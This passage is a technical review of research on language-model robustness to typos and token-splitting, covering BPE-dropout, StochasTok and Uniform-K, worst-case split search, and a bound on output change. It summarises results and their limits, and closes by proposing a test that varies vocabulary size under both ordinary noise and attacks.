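Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, studied both typos and BPE-dropout, but in separate experiments. When they added character errors to general knowledge, mathematics and programming questions, all the language models they tested, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, did worse. Random insertions, deletions and replacements did more damage than shuffling nearby letters. Shuffling whole tokens was generally less harmful than either, which suggests that models can use intact words in the wrong order more easily than misspelled ones.

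In the other experiment, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with BPE-dropout on tasks such as naming the fourth letter of a word. Skipping 20% of merges often improved the results. Skipping 60% or 80% usually made them worse, which they attributed to too little training. They present BPE-dropout as a way to reduce the problems they found, including those caused by typos, but they scored the fine-tuned models only on tasks about the structure of words, so the benefit for misspelled text remains untested.

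### Random splits and worst-case splits

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on random and worst-case splits of unchanged text into tokens. An attacker who can submit only text cannot choose the split, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical one. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing whether robustness to noise carries over to attacks than for modeling an attack on a spam filter.

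They mainly used StochasTok, a method from another 2026 paper. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same string, and repeats this a set number of times. BPE-dropout gives much less control over the number of splits. In one example sentence, skipping half of the merges produced anywhere from 6 to 44 extra splits.

StochasTok cannot produce every possible split. In the paper's example, "revolution" can be split into "re", "vol" and "ution", but StochasTok would first have to create "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore added two methods. StochasTok-Uni keeps StochasTok's way of distributing splits over tokens but can produce every split within a token. Uniform-K samples uniformly from all splits of the whole text at a set distance from the canonical one, and its tokens can cross the canonical token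 boundaries.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model with about one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% correctly with canonical splits. With splits drawn uniformly from all possible splits, accuracy fell by 29.8 points, to about 64%. The table shows how many points accuracy changed after fine-tuning on random splits.

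| Fine-tuning method | 0.1 splits per token | 0.5 splits per token | 1 split per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

With enough splitting in training, random splits at test time no longer did noticeable harm. Accuracy with canonical splits stayed between 93.6% and 96.2%.

To find the worst case, a program started from the canonical split, tried nearby splits, kept the most harmful one and repeated the search from there. The splits it found lowered accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K.

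These figures support both arguments about whether robustness carries over. Training on random splits prevented most of the damage from chosen splits, even though the model never trained on an attack. But chosen splits still lowered the score by at least about 25 points after training had made random splits harmless.

The paper also reports that StochasTok protects against worst-case splits significantly less well than the uniform methods do. In its results for a much smaller model, with 50 million parameters, the gap is modest. The scores below are percentage accuracy on a set of spelling tasks, with canonical splits in pre-training and one split per token in fine-tuning.

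| Fine-tuning method | Canonical split | Attack from canonical split | Attack from random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 62 | 7 | 2 |
| StochasTok | 71 | 39 | 33 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 70 | 38 | 34 |
| Uniform-K | 74 | 43 | 38 |

Uniform-K leads StochasTok by four or five points under attack, but it already leads by three points without one. Using any random splitting helps far more than switching from one method to another.

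In a further test on Llama-1b, all the methods did equally well against the simplest attack. When the attack searched more splits or started from a random one, models trained on a wider range of splits did better. Making the reachable splits equally likely, without adding new ones, brought no significant improvement. This fits the argument against carry-over, since the attack succeeded by using splits that training had left out.

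Random splits can help even without retraining. Steger and colleagues put five solved examples before each question for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy under attack was 18.8% with canonical splits in the examples, 50.4% with StochasTok splits and 49.2% with Uniform-K splits, so the uniform method had no advantage here.

Spelling questions probably exaggerate the effect of splitting, because the tokens hide or reveal the letters being asked about. With ten solved examples in canonical form, random splits of the question lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's score on the spelling questions by 13.6 points. On six general tests of science and common sense, they lowered it by 1.9 to 7.4 points. The effect on a topic or sentiment classifier would presumably be closer to that on the general tests.

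### A limit on the damage from changed tokens

Steger and colleagues also derive a bound on how far an attack can move a model's output. Let *f* be the network that follows the tokenizer, *v* the original token sequence and *ṽ* a sequence within *k* token changes of it. The bound on the worst change in output, averaged over texts, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\tilde v}\lVert f(\tilde v)-f(v)\rVert\right]\le\gamma=\sqrt{2}\,\lVert W\rVert\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2 C_1C_2\sqrt{k}$$

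*W* is the embedding table, and *d* is the number of values that represent each token. *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the weights in the attention, feed-forward and output layers.

In the proof, each token is a vector with a 1 in the position of its ID and 0s elsewhere. Replacing one token with another moves this vector a distance of √2, and replacing *k* tokens moves the whole input by at most √(2*k*). The embedding table can multiply that distance by at most ‖*W*‖. The remaining factors limit how much the later layers can increase it.

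The theorem assumes a Transformer with a single layer, activation functions that never enlarge a difference, and embeddings of limited size. Limiting the embedding size addresses the lack of a finite bound for standard Transformers. Llama-1b has many layers, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

The proof also covers only token replacements. Splitting "free" into "fr" and "ee" adds a token and moves every later token by one position, so the proof does not cover most of the attacks in the experiments. The formula also has no term for random splitting in training, which could lower the bound only by changing the weights. A measurement on Llama-1b gives better evidence that such training makes a model less sensitive. After fine-tuning on random splits, the model's internal representations of the same word under different splits were closer together, especially in its deeper layers.

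For misspellings, the √*k* term would favour vocabularies in which a typo changes few tokens. If all else were equal, the bound would be twice as large for a vocabulary in which a typo replaces four tokens as for one in which it replaces one. But the trained weights would also differ, because each vocabulary needs its own. In the proof, *C*₁ also grows with the number of tokens in the text, a factor that the theorem as stated leaves out. Small tokens therefore loosen the bound by making sequences longer.

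### Random splits and real changes in spelling

Steger and colleagues tested one model on altered text as well as altered splits. They pre-trained two versions of the 50-million-parameter model, one on canonical splits and one with StochasTok at half a split per token. Both versions then answered questions from Altıntaş and colleagues' TokSuite collection, using the tokenizer's normal splits. The table shows their accuracy in per cent for some question types.

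| Change in the text | Canonical pre-training | Random splits in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | 29.3 | 41.5 |
| Historical spelling | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Colloquial variants | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Abbreviations | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Contractions | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| All question types | 37.5 | 36.2 |

Keyboard errors and old spellings became less of a problem, as expected if practice with small pieces helps with unfamiliar words. Colloquial variants, abbreviations and contractions became more of a problem. Many of these forms are common online, so a model trained on canonical splits can learn their usual tokens. Splitting them at random gives the model less practice with those tokens. If this explanation is right, the same training can make a model more robust to rare misspellings and less robust to recurring ones.

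The evidence for it is slight. The keyboard scores correspond to 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, a difference of five questions, and the colloquial scores to 17 and 14 out of 40. The comparison also includes only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of the pattern. The misspellings were not chosen to fool either model.

### Varying the vocabulary under both kinds of test

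None of these studies varies vocabulary size while measuring accuracy on both inconsistent writing and attacks. Kanjirangat and colleagues varied vocabulary size in their dialect experiments but included no attack. Tan and colleagues attacked classifiers that used a single WordPiece vocabulary. Steger and colleagues tested models with vocabularies ranging from about 50,000 to 262,000 tokens, but those models also differ in size, design and training data.

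A direct test would need text with inconsistent spelling and labels that do not depend on it, such as dialect posts sorted by topic. The test could then compare classifiers that differ only in vocabulary, first on spellings from unfamiliar writers and then against a search for the most damaging single edit. If the same vocabulary did best on both, the choice of vocabulary would carry over from ordinary noise to attacks. The Reddit and TokSuite results are a reason to test random typos as well, since a vocabulary could handle those well and still fail the other two tests.
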